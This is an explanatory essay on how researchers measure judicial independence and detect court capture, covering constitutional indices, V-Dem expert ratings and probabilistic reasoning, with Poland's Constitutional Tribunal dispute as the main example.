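# How to measure judicial independence and tell, as it happens, that a court has been captured

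## What judicial independence and court capture are

Judicial independence means that judges decide cases on the law and the facts, without improper pressure from governments, litigants or anyone else with power over them, and that their decisions take effect. The main human rights treaties promise a trial before an independent tribunal, and about 65% of national constitutions expressly declare judicial independence, according to a 2008 count that Kosař and Spáč (2022) cite in *Judicial Independence*. Court capture is one way of losing that independence. It happens when people in power gain enough control over a court to get the rulings they want. Researchers cannot observe either condition directly, so they infer both from written rules, experts' ratings, events such as dismissals, and the rulings themselves.

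The question becomes practical when someone must decide whether to act on a ruling. By November 2026, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, the 15-member court that rules on whether laws are constitutional, had issued 85 rulings that the government refused to publish. On 18 November the Supreme Court resolved that the Tribunal's rulings take effect even without publication, provided that the judges who gave them had taken their oath before the president. The justice minister replied that this resolution was itself invalid because unlawfully appointed judges had issued it (Notes from Poland, 2026, *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal*). So an official who looked to the Supreme Court for an answer would find its standing disputed too.

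Judges sometimes have to decide whether another court is independent. In a Polish case about crossword magazines, a chamber of the Supreme Court set aside a final judgment from 2006, and the case went back to a civil court that doubted the chamber was a court at all. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-225/22* (2025) that the civil court had to check how the chamber's judges were appointed, and had to treat the chamber's ruling as null and void where the primacy of EU law required it. Judges may also have to assess a foreign country's entire court system. Most US states have adopted one of two uniform acts under which a court must refuse to recognize a foreign judgment if the foreign system as a whole lacks impartial tribunals, even if the particular trial was fair, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Enforcing Chinese Judgments* explains. An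 AI agent would face much the same problem if developers adopted law-following AI, a proposal to design agents that refuse illegal orders and illegal means, because the agent would need to know whose interpretation of the law counts.

### Rules, practice, and two meanings of practice

De jure independence is the protection judges have under written rules, such as those on tenure, appointment and removal. De facto independence is how far judges actually decide cases free of outside pressure and have their decisions obeyed. One is a poor guide to the other, since *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence* (Ríos-Figueroa and Staton, 2012) compared 13 measures and found that scores for rules correlate weakly at best with scores for practice, and in some cases negatively.

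Scholars also mean two different things by independence in practice. One is autonomy, which a judge has if her decisions reflect only her own sincere evaluation of the case. The other is power, which Ríos-Figueroa and Staton call "influence". A judge has power if she is autonomous and governments carry out her decisions even when they'd rather not. A judge who decides sincerely but whose rulings the government ignores has autonomy without power.

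*A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012* (Linzer and Staton, 2015) uses a statistical model to combine eight existing indicators into one yearly estimate per country. It measures power because Linzer and Staton doubt that autonomy can be measured by itself, since what a judge expects to happen after a ruling affects how she rules. Suppose she thinks a decree is unlawful but upholds it because she expects the government to ignore a ruling against it, and fears that open defiance would damage the court. Her ruling then reflects both her reading of the law and her forecast of the government's reaction, and an outsider who has only the ruling can't separate the two. The argument depends on judges behaving this strategically, as Linzer and Staton acknowledge. The problem mostly disappears where judges can count on being obeyed, but those are also the courts people doubt least.

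Compliance is also an unclear sign of independence because, as Ríos-Figueroa and Staton point out, a court that never orders the government to do anything unwelcome will have perfect compliance. Noncompliance can also mean opposite things. In *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing*, Versteeg (2026) counts the refusal to publish decisions among the measures that Poland's government used from 2015 to bring the Tribunal under political control. The present government, from the opposing camp, also refuses to publish the Tribunal's rulings, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-448/23* (2025) that the Tribunal is not an independent tribunal. On the power concept, both refusals lower the court's independence in the same way, although the earlier one was an attack on a working court and the later one is, at least in the government's view, a response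 to a broken one.

### Interference against resistance

Kosař and Spáč try to join these ideas by treating independence as the result of a contest between powerful actors' capacity and willingness to interfere improperly with the courts and judges' resistance and ability to withstand that interference. Capacity depends on the available channels, which can be formal, such as appointments, budgets and discipline, or informal, such as a telephone call. Willingness depends partly on what the actors risk by interfering and partly on whether they believe in the rule of law. Judges resist more easily when the press and the public support them.

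Under this definition, a court that nobody has the means to pressure is in a very different position from one that the present government merely chooses not to pressure, even if neither has a record of interference. A change of government could alter the second court's position overnight. The powerful actors may also be judges. In Slovakia, judicial leaders used their own powers to punish critics and reward allies, a pattern Kosař and Spáč describe as "dependent judges within independent judiciary".

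They separate three levels at which to look:

- De jure institutional independence concerns who holds the formal powers over judges and courts.
- De facto institutional independence concerns how the holders use those powers, for instance in choosing, promoting and removing judges.
- Output independence concerns whether decisions consistently favour some actor.

De facto independence in the broader sense covers both how powers are used and the output. Kosař and Spáč insist that the link between levels is only an assumption. The contest starts again at each level, so independence can rise or fall between the statute and the judgment. Franklin Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the US Supreme Court, for example, met public opposition and never became law. A judicial council that looks excellent on paper may give a clique of senior judges the power of patronage.

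### Capture, and what resembles it

A court is captured when its decisions on matters important to those in power follow their wishes because they control its members, powers or procedures. A government that wins its cases has captured the court only if its control explains the wins.

Kosař and Spáč define capture more narrowly. They call a judiciary captured if actors with formal powers to modify it use those powers to make it consistently deliver what they want. If actors without such powers skew the results through informal channels, they call it rigged. Their example is Guatemala, where organised crime secured the outcomes it wanted. In *An Entrepreneurial View of Judicial Capture* (2025), Morales Forte calls Guatemala's courts captured, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks because he is describing different actors. These were lawyers and law schools that gained influence over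 the committees that nominate the highest judges, and so had a formal means of shaping the courts. As his case shows, captors can be outside government. International IDEA's *State Capture* (2025) likewise allows for captors inside state institutions, outside them, or both.

Judges who share the government's views will often rule for it without being pressured. Kosař and Spáč class this as a biased judiciary, and give the courts of apartheid South Africa as an extreme example. To separate agreement from control, one can ask whether the court would have ruled the other way had the government wanted the opposite result. Judges ruling from conviction would not have. But this test fails if the government chose the judges. A government can pack a court, which means changing its size or membership so that appointees of those in power form the majority. If those appointees are sincere believers,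 each judge is fully autonomous but the court is still captured, because a government with other wishes would have appointed judges with other beliefs. The test therefore has to cover how the judges were chosen as well as how they decide.

The line between ordinary political appointments and capture is hard to draw. US presidents pick federal judges who are ideologically close to them, and Kosař and Spáč note that people do not see this as a serious risk to independence because these appointments have traditionally worked this way. Filling vacancies as they arise under settled rules seems different from creating or emptying seats in order to fill them, but the difference is probably one of degree. This is the least precise part of the definition.

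Caution is hard to tell apart from capture because a cautious court also bends to the government. Judges who expect retaliation may avoid politically explosive cases and give way in those they can't avoid. Litigants who foresee this don't sue, so the hardest cases never reach the court. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton warn that such a court can look both autonomous and influential to anyone who counts only its decisions. It has little de facto independence, but nobody controls it, and it may start ruling against a government that has grown weak. Caution gradually turns into capture once the government also runs the body that disciplines judges. World Politics Review's *When Is Judicial Reform Anti-Democratic?* identifies control of appointment and disciplinary bodies as a common aim of governments that seek to capture judiciaries.

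Some courts were never independent. Morales Forte distinguishes the capture of Guatemala's courts from cases where authoritarian rulers designed courts to protect their own interests. Guatemala's courts helped force out a president who tried to dissolve Congress in 1993, and they weakened another illiberal project in 2003. A coalition threatened by corruption cases then took them over between 2017 and 2023. The distinction may matter little to litigants, but it matters for detection because a court that has always obeyed shows no break in its record, so any method that looks for change will miss it.

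An attack on a court isn't yet capture. Versteeg observes that governments around the world respond to unwelcome decisions with jurisdiction stripping (removing a class of cases, or a remedy, from a court's power), new appointment rules or a larger bench. Some of these attempts fail. Attempts to undo a capture can look much the same from outside. In 2026 Poland's new parliamentary majority elected eight judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, enough for a majority of its seats, and the country's president refused to swear in five of them. On 30 October one of the new judges declared the Tribunal's president suspended and herself in charge, which the country's president called a forcible takeover, according to Fakti.bg's *EC urges Nawrocki to accept eight new judges elected by Polish parliament* (2026). In November a disciplinary panel of the Tribunal suspended the Tribunal's president for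 twelve months, as Infobae reported in *Crisis política en Polonia* (2026). Both camps claim to defend the rule of law, so an observer who took either one's word would be choosing a side. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, sees a risk that a court's authority will come to depend on political allegiance.

### Which court, and for which cases

Independence can vary by judge, court and type of case. A court may decide divorces and disputes over unpaid invoices impartially but rule for the government in every election dispute. Kosař and Spáč note that the whole judiciary has lost its independence if powerful actors can get their way on appeal to the highest court, even if all the lower courts decide independently.

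Legal tests of judicial independence differ in what they assess. The Court of Justice of the European Union assesses the panel, and in the crossword case it held that a single irregularly appointed judge deprives a panel of its status as an independent tribunal. The American rule on foreign judgments assesses a whole national system. Neither is a test for capture. The European rule depends on how judges were appointed, so a panel that decides fairly can fail, and a court that a government had filled with obedient judges without breaking any rule could pass. Under the American rule, a good commercial court can fail because of what happens in political trials elsewhere in the country.

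### Two kinds of error

Anyone who judges a court can raise a false alarm, by calling an independent court captured, or make a miss, by failing to recognise a captured one. How often each error occurs depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is how often capture occurs among comparable courts in a given period, before considering any evidence about this court. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the court is captured than if it is not.

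Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of 100 comparable courts are captured over a decade. The government takes a majority on the body that appoints judges in 4 of those 5 cases (a probability of 0.8) and in 19 of the other 95 (0.2), so the likelihood ratio of this sign is 0.8/0.2, or 4. An observer who treats every such takeover as a capture will be right 4 times, raise 19 false alarms and miss one captured court. The chance that a court with such a takeover is captured is therefore 4 in 23, about 17%.

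The calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of capture start at 5 to 95, and multiplying by 4 gives 20 to 95, the same 17%. A second sign of equal strength, unconnected with the first, brings the odds to 80 to 95, or about 46%, and a third brings them to 320 to 95, or about 77%. If only 1 court in 100 were captured, the first sign would raise the probability to only about 4%.

A critical US State Department report can be weaker evidence of court capture than it sounds. A New York court once refused to recognise a Chinese judgment because of State Department reports about corruption and a lack of judicial independence in China, but an appeal court swiftly overturned the decision (Transnational Litigation Blog). Dodge (2023), who opposes judging whole foreign systems this way, notes that the State Department raises concerns about judicial independence, corruption or both in 141 other countries.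 If 50 of the world's roughly 195 countries have captured courts and all 50 are criticised in the reports, which is a generous assumption, then 92 of the remaining 145 countries are criticised too. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6, and a critical report raises the probability of capture from 26% to 35%. The details of a report may be much stronger evidence than the fact that it is critical.

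Treating a court as captured makes sense when the probability of capture times the harm of a miss (treating a captured court as independent) exceeds the probability of independence times the harm of a false alarm (treating an independent court as captured). If the odds of capture are 4 to 19, a miss would have to do almost five times as much harm as a false alarm. Both rejecting and accepting a court's judgments can harm litigants. Verfassungsblog's *Null and Void* (2025) describes ordinary Poles whose proceedings are suspended because higher courts' judgments are void. In December 2026, the European Court of Human Rights awarded compensation to a Polish citizen because irregularly appointed judges had sat in his case before the Tribunal, as OKO.press reported in *Polska zapłaci 44 tys. zł za udział wadliwych sędziów dublerów w TK* (2026). American judges have mostly preferred to risk a miss.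 According to *New York Court Denies Enforcement of Chinese Judgment on Systemic Due Process*, the leading refusals to enforce foreign judgments on systemic grounds concerned Liberia during its civil war, when the judicial system had collapsed, and an Iranian judgment against the sister of the deposed Shah.

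## Scoring the written guarantees

Anyone can read a constitution, so the written rules are the obvious place to start when judging a court. The economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt scored them in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003), which introduced one index of de jure independence and one of de facto independence. Voigt, Gutmann and Feld (2014) repeated this with the same questionnaire and newer data in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On*. They wanted facts that anybody could check, so they asked judges, lawyers, professors and activists about rules and events in their country instead of asking them to rate its courts.

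Both indices cover only a country's highest court, which may be a constitutional court or a general supreme court. Higher courts can overrule lower ones, and a government can pressure one court more easily than hundreds. The scores therefore provide little direct information about lower courts, such as a provincial criminal court.

### Twelve items and an average

The de jure index has twelve items. Each gives a country between 0 and 1 points, and more points mean more protection:

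1. Whether the constitution establishes the court and fixes its powers, its procedures, access to it, and the judges' terms and number.
2. How hard the constitution is to amend.
3. Who chooses the judges. Selection by other judges or legal professionals scores highest, and appointment by one powerful politician scores lowest.
4. How long judges serve, with the most points for life tenure or tenure until a retirement age.
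5. Whether their terms are renewable, which costs points because judges may try to please whoever can reappoint them.
6. How judges can lose office, with the most points if only a judicial procedure can remove them.
7. Whether a rule protects their pay against cuts.
8. Whether they earn as much as professors, private lawyers and the justice minister.
9. Who can bring a case, from any person affected down to other branches of government only.
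10. Whether a general rule allocates cases to judges, or the chief justice decides.
11. Whether the court can review the constitutionality of laws.
12. Whether the court has to publish its reasons, and whether dissenting opinions appear too.

A country's score is the simple average of the items for which there are data. Voigt and colleagues weight all items equally because they know of no theory that would justify different weights. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton object that some items, such as access to the court, belong to a different concept. Voigt and colleagues argue that independence has no effect without access, and that judicial review gives courts formal power against the legislature. Both defences make much more sense if independence includes power than if it only means autonomy.

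The table below scores Poland's 1997 constitution as an example, using a simplified, illustrative scale. The most protective answer gets 1 point, the least protective gets 0, and anything between gets 0.5. An item with several yes-or-no parts gets the average of their scores. The table omits five items (removal, the two on pay, case allocation and the publication of reasons) because the constitution leaves them largely to ordinary law.

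| Item | Rule on the Constitutional Tribunal | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the constitution | Fixes its existence, powers, access, terms and number of judges, but leaves procedure to statute | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Amendment | Needs a two-thirds majority in the lower house, but only one branch of government has to agree | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Selection | The lower house elects the judges | 0.5 |
| Term | Nine years | 0.5 |
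| Renewal | No second term | 1 |
| Access | Individuals can complain, but only about laws that infringed their constitutional rights | 0.5 |
| Review | Can strike down statutes | 1 |

The points add up to 4.67, and dividing by seven gives 0.67. But the amendment item also depends on whether majorities have to vote at different points in time. The Senate votes after the lower house, so another reader could reasonably answer yes, which would raise the score to 0.71.

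Judgment calls like this may partly explain why scores changed so much between the two waves. Poland's published score fell from 0.693 in 2003 to 0.538 in the update, although nobody had amended the constitution's rules on the Tribunal. Australia's fell from 0.817 to 0.575 without any constitutional amendment, while Japan, whose constitution has never changed, stayed at about 0.62. Across countries, the standard deviation of the change between waves was 0.155, slightly larger than the standard deviation of the scores themselves (0.142). Some of these changes must reflect real reforms, including reforms of ordinary law. But they are large for an index of written rules, and a difference of 0.1 between two countries probably means nothing.

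A score based on the constitution also misses changes in a court that leave the text unchanged. The Tribunal of 2010 scores 0.67, and so does the Tribunal of 2025, which the Court of Justice of the European Union held was not an independent tribunal.

### Do protections add up?

*Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg 2014) uses a shorter list of constitutional features: whether the constitution declares the judiciary independent, gives judges life tenure, involves a judicial council or more than one actor in selecting them, makes the removal procedure difficult, limits the grounds for removal, and protects salaries. It leaves out amendment, access, case allocation, review and published reasons. Under this coding the Polish Tribunal would get nothing for selection, because one chamber of parliament elects its judges alone. In the Feld-Voigt average the same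 weakness takes off about half a point out of twelve.

Melton and Ginsburg also disagree with Feld and Voigt about how protections combine. Suppose a constitution gives judges eleven of the twelve protections on the Feld-Voigt list, including life tenure and secure pay, but lets the president dismiss them at will. The average is 11/12, or 0.92, yet the judges are as exposed as if they had no tenure at all. In a 2012 version of their paper, Melton and Ginsburg suggested multiplying some of the components, which would make the score 0. Voigt and colleagues kept the average so that their two waves would be comparable.

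When Melton and Ginsburg tested the features against independence in practice, most had no detectable effect. Only the rules on selection and removal mattered, and they worked in combination. This is plausible because a government can still appoint obedient judges if it can't dismiss them, or threaten judges with dismissal if it can't choose them. Assessing a court therefore means reading its selection and removal rules closely instead of counting all the features.

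### A score for practice

Feld and Voigt's de facto index has eight items, again scored from 0 to 1 and averaged. It asks:

- how long judges on the highest court have actually served on average, at 0.05 points a year up to a maximum of 1 at twenty years
- whether actual terms have deviated from the terms in the law
- whether any judge has lost office early
- whether the number of judges has changed
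- whether judges' pay has kept its real value
- whether the court's budget has kept its real value
- whether the court's legal basis has changed
- how often other branches have failed to act when a ruling needed their action.

Judges of Germany's constitutional court serve twelve years, which limits Germany to 0.6 on the first item. Its published score is 0.943, the average of 0.6 and six perfect scores, which would be consistent with a clean record and one missing item. A court with Poland's nine-year terms can't score more than 0.45 on the first item, however well everyone behaves.

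The index covers events between 1970 and 2010, and Voigt and colleagues call it "very sticky". They wanted this because they were interested in the reputation a government builds over decades, but it makes the index nearly useless for dating a capture. If a government dismissed a judge in 2010 for the first time in forty years, its score on that item would fall from 1 to 0 and its average by 0.125. A country whose only dismissal happened in 1971 would lose just as much.

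A completely obedient court can also score very well. Voigt and colleagues give the example of a dictator who appoints family and friends as judges. As long as they do what he wants, he has no reason to dismiss them or cut their budget, and every item stays high. The published scores suggest this happens. Laos has 0.850, Myanmar 0.971 and Sudan 0.829, while the United States has 0.543 and Japan 0.517. Missing data also affect the scores. Iran's 0.933 is based on only three of the eight items, the minimum for inclusion.

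The de facto index does seem to contain some information. In a sample of 104 countries, Voigt and colleagues estimate that moving from 0 to 1 on it is associated with economic growth about 1.3 percentage points faster per year, and they detect no effect for the de jure index. But the de facto index doesn't distinguish obedient courts from independent ones, so it is an unreliable standard for testing whether written rules work.

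### Whether rules predict practice

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help to predict the other in a linear way. For the original 2003 indices, Ríos-Figueroa and Staton report a correlation between rules and practice of 0.20. In the update it is −0.01, across 114 countries. The countries are spread over every combination, as these examples, picked for contrast from the update, show:

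| Country | De jure score | De facto score |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.858 | 0.944 |
| Botswana | 0.825 | 0.960 |
| Philippines | 0.934 | 0.486 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 0.820 | 0.270 |
| United Kingdom | 0.385 | 0.950 |
| Laos | 0.307 | 0.850 |
| Malaysia | 0.389 | 0.270 |
| Morocco | 0.326 | 0.320 |

Noise in the scores could be hiding a real relationship between rules and practice. Between the two waves, de jure scores correlate at only 0.47 and de facto scores at 0.35. If all of that instability were error, even perfectly matched rules and practice would show a correlation of only about 0.41 (the square root of 0.47 × 0.35). A true correlation of 0.4 would show up as roughly 0.16, which is just inside the margin of error around −0.01 in a sample of this size. Some of the instability reflects real change in countries, so the error is smaller than this and could hide less. The update therefore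 counts heavily against a strong link but doesn't exclude a moderate one.

Other measures show a slightly more positive relationship between rules and practice. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton's three measures of rules and ten of practice make 30 pairs. The correlations range from −0.13 to 0.49 and average about 0.21, and four are negative. The highest is between an index of constitutional provisions and a measure of constraints on the executive that also counts those imposed by legislatures. Even in that pair, the index accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the second measure.

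Hayo and Voigt (2007) found that de jure independence was the most important predictor of de facto independence, although the correlation between the two was weak. Metelska-Szaniawska and Lewkowicz (2021) found no positive relationship in post-socialist states, and if anything a weakly negative one.

A high de jure score may be better evidence that a country is a democracy than that its judges are independent. Autocracies promise less judicial independence than other countries, with a correlation of −0.37 in the update, and parliamentary democracies promise more. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton reran a 2004 study by La Porta and colleagues that had linked judicial rules to political rights. In that test, the Feld-Voigt de jure index predicted political rights and the de facto index did not. However, part of the original finding seems to depend on which countries had data. When Ríos-Figueroa and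 Staton estimated the missing values, many of them for poorer countries, the effect of La Porta's measure fell from 1.64 to 0.73 and was no longer statistically significant.

### Why the results disagree

Three measures of de jure judicial independence, the protections written into law, correlate with one another at only 0.21 to 0.29. One reason is that they count different rules. La Porta and colleagues look at judges' tenure and at whether rulings are a source of law, whereas an index based on Linda Camp Keith's work scores seven guarantees derived from United Nations principles, including a ban on trying civilians in military courts. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton conclude that countries don't pick from a common bundle of good rules. If they did, measuring different parts of the bundle would give similar scores.

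The correlation a study finds between rules and practice can also depend on which countries it includes, even if its measures are sound. Gutmann and Voigt found no correlation worldwide, a negative one among democracies and a positive one among non-democracies.

Some measures of practice also include formal rules, which raises the correlation between the two. Under the widely used coding by Cingranelli and Richards, a judiciary can be "fully independent" only if its top judges have at least seven years' tenure and the courts can review legislation. The combined estimate by Linzer and Staton, which Melton and Ginsburg used to measure practice, takes this coding as one of its inputs. The Feld-Voigt de facto index has the opposite problem, because any change to the court's legal basis since 1970 lowers the score. A country that rewrote its constitution in the 1990s to protect its judges would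 therefore score higher on rules but lower on practice.

### Why good rules and bad practice go together

Better measurement would probably not close the gap completely, because there are good reasons for it to exist.

Countries often write strong guarantees because they lack independence. The United Kingdom has little in writing and scores 0.950 for practice, while Romania has one of the highest scores for written guarantees, 0.919, but scores only 0.571 for practice. Voigt and colleagues expect younger constitutions to score better on paper because they were drafted after these protections had become standard. A government that investors distrust also has more to gain from promising independent courts than one whose courts already have a good reputation. If these explanations are right, a long list of guarantees may reflect past trouble. Metelska-Szaniawska has found that in post-socialist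 states the gap between text and practice is larger where constitutions are longer and more complicated.

Governments also ignore rules. Poland's constitution still requires the immediate publication of the Tribunal's judgments on the constitutionality of laws, so reading it cannot reveal the government's refusals to publish them.

The explanation that matters most for detection is capture within the rules. With nine-year terms, about 1.7 of the Polish Tribunal's 15 seats fall vacant each year if the vacancies are evenly spread. A party that keeps its majority in the lower house for five years can lawfully elect eight judges, a majority of the court. The de jure score stays the same, and so does the de facto score, because nobody has dismissed a judge, cut a budget or disobeyed a ruling.

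Where strong rules are a response to weak courts, stronger written protection could even be a slight sign of less independence. Where governments ignore the rules, the level of written protection is irrelevant, and an observer has to look at compliance. Where capture happens within the rules, the text is still useful because it shows which body an aspiring captor would need a majority on.

### What the rules are good for

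The level of written protection is weak evidence of a court's independence in practice. Suppose rules and practice both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.20, the figure for the original indices. A court with below-median rules then has a 56% chance of below-median independence in practice, against 50% for a court picked at random, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.3. At the highest of the 30 correlations, 0.49, the chance would be 66% and the ratio about 2. Neither ratio should change a careful observer's estimate much, and below-median independence is much more common than capture.

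Constitutional changes track changes in practice better than the level of the rules tracks the level of practice. Hayo and Voigt coded about two dozen aspects of judicial independence in constitutions and measured how they changed between 1990 and 2005. Voigt and colleagues compared these changes with those between their own two waves, and found a correlation of 0.28 with changes in the de jure index and 0.37 with changes in the de facto index. The correlation doesn't show which came first, and a new regime may well change both at once. This matters less for detecting capture than for explaining it, because a constitutional change can be a useful sign of capture even if it isn't the cause.

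A change in the rules is also quick to observe, because anybody can compare a new statute with the old one on the day it appears, and often earlier, while it is still a bill. The published indices are much slower, with eleven years between the two Feld-Voigt waves, so it is better to read the law itself and use the index as a checklist. Melton and Ginsburg's results suggest starting with the rules on selection and removal.

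Deciding whether a change helps or harms independence still requires judgment. Feld and Voigt's de facto index counts every change in the number of judges as harmful. This is a sensible precaution against court packing, but it also penalises a country that adds judges to clear a backlog. A new selection rule can give a government more power or less, and sometimes both sides will say it restores independence.

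The takeover of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal needed no constitutional amendment, only measures such as ordinary statutes and appointments. An observer therefore has to follow not just the constitution but also the statutes and the court's internal rules, which a simple majority, or sometimes the court's president alone, can change within days.

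## Using expert ratings and surveys

Lawyers and scholars who have followed a court for years may have a good idea of how its judges decide in practice, which statutes don't show. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts per country the same questions about each year and turns their answers into yearly scores. Its March 2026 release includes 2025 scores for 179 countries.

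### What V-Dem asks about courts

The table shortens the questions from the March 2025 codebook. A higher number always means a better situation for the courts.

| Item | What the experts judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| High court independence | How often the court's decisions in cases that matter to the government merely reflect its wishes, whatever the court sincerely thinks of the legal record | 0 always, 1 usually, 2 about half the time, 3 seldom, 4 never |
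| Lower court independence | The same, for all judges outside the high court | The same |
| Compliance with high court | How often the government complies with important decisions it disagrees with | 0 never, 1 seldom, 2 about half the time, 3 usually, 4 always |
| Compliance with judiciary | The same, for all other courts | The same |
| Court packing | Whether anyone added judgeships that year for political reasons | 0 massively and everywhere, 1 a few on very important courts, 2 a few, 3 no, or not for political reasons |
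| Judicial purges | Whether judges lost their posts arbitrarily that year | 0 massive purge, 1 a few very important removals, 2 a few removals, 3 removals but no sign of arbitrariness, 4 no removals |
| Attacks on the judiciary | How often the government publicly attacked the courts' integrity | 0 daily or weekly, 1 nearly every month, 2 more than once, 3 rarely, 4 never |
| Judicial reform | Whether changes to the courts' formal powers affected their ability to control arbitrary use of state power | 0 reduced it, 1 no change, 2 improved it |

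The "high court" is the constitutional court if a country has one. In Poland this is the Constitutional Tribunal, so the Polish Supreme Court shares a single "lower court" score with every district court. In the United States the high court is the Supreme Court, and in all federal countries the experts consider only the federal courts.

V-Dem's question about high court independence is about autonomy. V-Dem tells its experts that an autonomous court can still side with the government, because the government may have the better argument. A long run of government victories therefore shouldn't lower the score by itself. The expert has to judge whether the judges believed what they wrote, and Linzer and Staton doubt that an outsider can do this.

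Taken literally, the question also misses some captured courts. The right answer for a court packed with sincere believers is 4, because its decisions never "merely" reflect the government's wishes. The question also works badly when the captor loses an election, as happened in Poland. An expert who followed the wording strictly would have to answer that the Tribunal's decisions never merely reflect the present government's wishes, and that the government seldom or never complies with them. Those scores would match those of an independent court facing a lawless government. Experts may well ignore the literal wording in such a case, but they may do so in different ways.

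The packing item covers only new judgeships, which is narrower than the usual meaning of court packing. The Polish Tribunal had 15 seats both before and after its takeover, so the item doesn't cover what happened there. An expert could record the takeover only under other items, such as reform or high court independence.

The scores for packing, purges, attacks and reform cover only what happened in a given year. A government that dismisses a third of the country's judges one year and none the next scores near 0 and then 4, even though the courts in the second year are still the ones the purge produced. These scores therefore need to be read over several years, with attention to the lowest score.

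Yearly averages can also understate a drop that happens late in the year. V-Dem lets experts give the exact day of a change, then averages the item over the days of the year. If an item falls from 4 to 0 on 1 December, that year's average is 4 × 334/365, or 3.66, and the full drop appears in the next year's score. V-Dem also publishes a version of the dataset by date, which avoids this problem when the experts have supplied dates.

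### The index of judicial constraints

V-Dem combines some of these items into an index of judicial constraints on the executive, which runs from 0 to 1. Users often treat it as a measure of judicial independence. Its five components are high court independence, lower court independence, the two compliance items, and an item on whether the executive respects the constitution (V-Dem 2026). The index leaves out packing, purges, attacks and reform. A government could dismiss half the constitutional court without changing the index, as long as the experts saw no change in rulings, compliance or respect for the constitution.

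V-Dem estimates the index with factor analysis, which finds the one quantity that best explains why the five items rise and fall together. Items get more weight when this quantity leaves less of their variation unexplained. The unexplained share, which V-Dem publishes, is about 34% for each compliance item, 40% for lower court independence, 41% for high court independence and 55% for respect for the constitution. Under the standard formula for such scores, the two compliance items would together carry about half the weight, and high court independence about a fifth.

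The index can understate the capture of a single court. If a government takes over the constitutional court, leaves the other courts alone and obeys every ruling, only the item for high court independence has to fall, and that item has a fifth of the weight. The compliance items may stay high because they cover decisions the government disagrees with, and a captured court makes hardly any. An observer who cares about one court should look at the item for high court independence instead of the index.

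### From five opinions to one score

Expert ratings aren't directly comparable. One lawyer may say a court "seldom" bows to the government when another would say it does so about half the time, and some experts pay more attention than others. V-Dem handles these differences with a statistical model. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and how V-Dem chooses its experts.

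V-Dem aims for at least five experts per item and averaged 5.1 per country and survey in the 2026 release. At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country. About 85% of the experts are academics, and the rest include senior analysts, editors and judges. V-Dem rejects candidates with close ties to parties or senior officials, and it keeps the experts' names secret, partly because taking part could be dangerous in some countries. Outsiders therefore can't check who rated a court, but V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) offers a file with each anonymous expert's ratings and an estimate of that expert's reliability.

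The model assumes that a court has a true level of independence, z, on a continuous scale. This level is a latent variable, meaning that nobody can observe it and the model estimates it from imperfect indicators. Each expert perceives z with some error and has their own thresholds between one answer and the next. In the usual form of such a model, the probability that an expert gives answer k or lower is Φ(τₖ − βz), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, τₖ is the expert's threshold above answer k, and β is the expert's reliability.

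Suppose two experts with β = 1 rate a court with z = 0.5. The lenient expert moves from "about half the time" to "seldom" at 0, and the strict one at 0.8. The lenient expert has a 69% probability of answering "seldom" or "never", and the strict one 38%, although both are rating the same court. If the lenient expert had a β of 3, the probability would rise to 93%, because a reliable expert rarely ends up on the wrong side of a threshold. The model uses the pattern of agreement and disagreement in the experts' answers to estimate z and each expert's thresholds and reliability, and it gives more weight to reliable experts.

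If every expert rates only one country, low scores for Poland could mean that Polish courts are in trouble or that Polish experts are strict, and data about Poland alone can't show which. V-Dem therefore uses bridge coders, experts who rate more than one country over many years. If a Polish expert rates Poland 1 and Germany 3, and German experts rate Germany 4, the Polish expert is probably about one step too strict, and the model raises Poland's estimate accordingly. About 12% of the experts are bridge coders, and they rate 2.5 countries on average. Coppedge and colleagues give the number of bridge coders as 600 in one passage and 700 in another.

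V-Dem also asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented cases, called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same description, so different ratings can only come from different standards or carelessness. Coppedge and colleagues concede that bridge coding still doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing countries. To reduce the problem, they treat a run of years in which no expert changed a rating as a single year, which gives the bridge coders more influence. Comparisons of one country with itself over time depend much less on these corrections.

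### Reading a change against the interval

Each published score comes with a range that has a 68% probability of containing the true value, if the model is right. That is roughly one standard deviation on either side, so a 95% range would be about twice as wide. The range is wider when experts disagree or when few of them have rated the case.

The American scores for 2025 show how to use the V-Dem range. On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. The range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, so the standard deviation is about 0.055. If the range for 2024 was just as wide and the errors in the two years were unrelated, the standard deviation of the change would be 0.055 × √2, or 0.078. The fall of 0.18 is 2.3 times that, so on those assumptions the chance that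 there was no fall is about 1%.

The same calculation gives a weaker result for the electoral democracy index, which fell from 0.84 to 0.74 (range 0.69 to 0.79). The fall is only 1.4 standard deviations, and the chance that there was no fall is about 8%.

Both calculations are probably too cautious. Mostly the same experts rate both years, and one who is too strict in 2024 will be too strict in 2025 as well, so much of the error cancels in the difference between the two scores. An analyst who needs the exact probability can download V-Dem's full set of simulated values for an item and count how often the later year is lower.

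Comparing two scores by whether their ranges overlap can suggest a change that isn't real or hide one that is. When two 68% ranges of equal width just touch, the scores are two standard deviations of a single score apart, but that is only 1.4 standard deviations of the change if the errors are unrelated. A single item such as high court independence rests on about five expert opinions, so its range can be wide enough to hide a real takeover in its first year.

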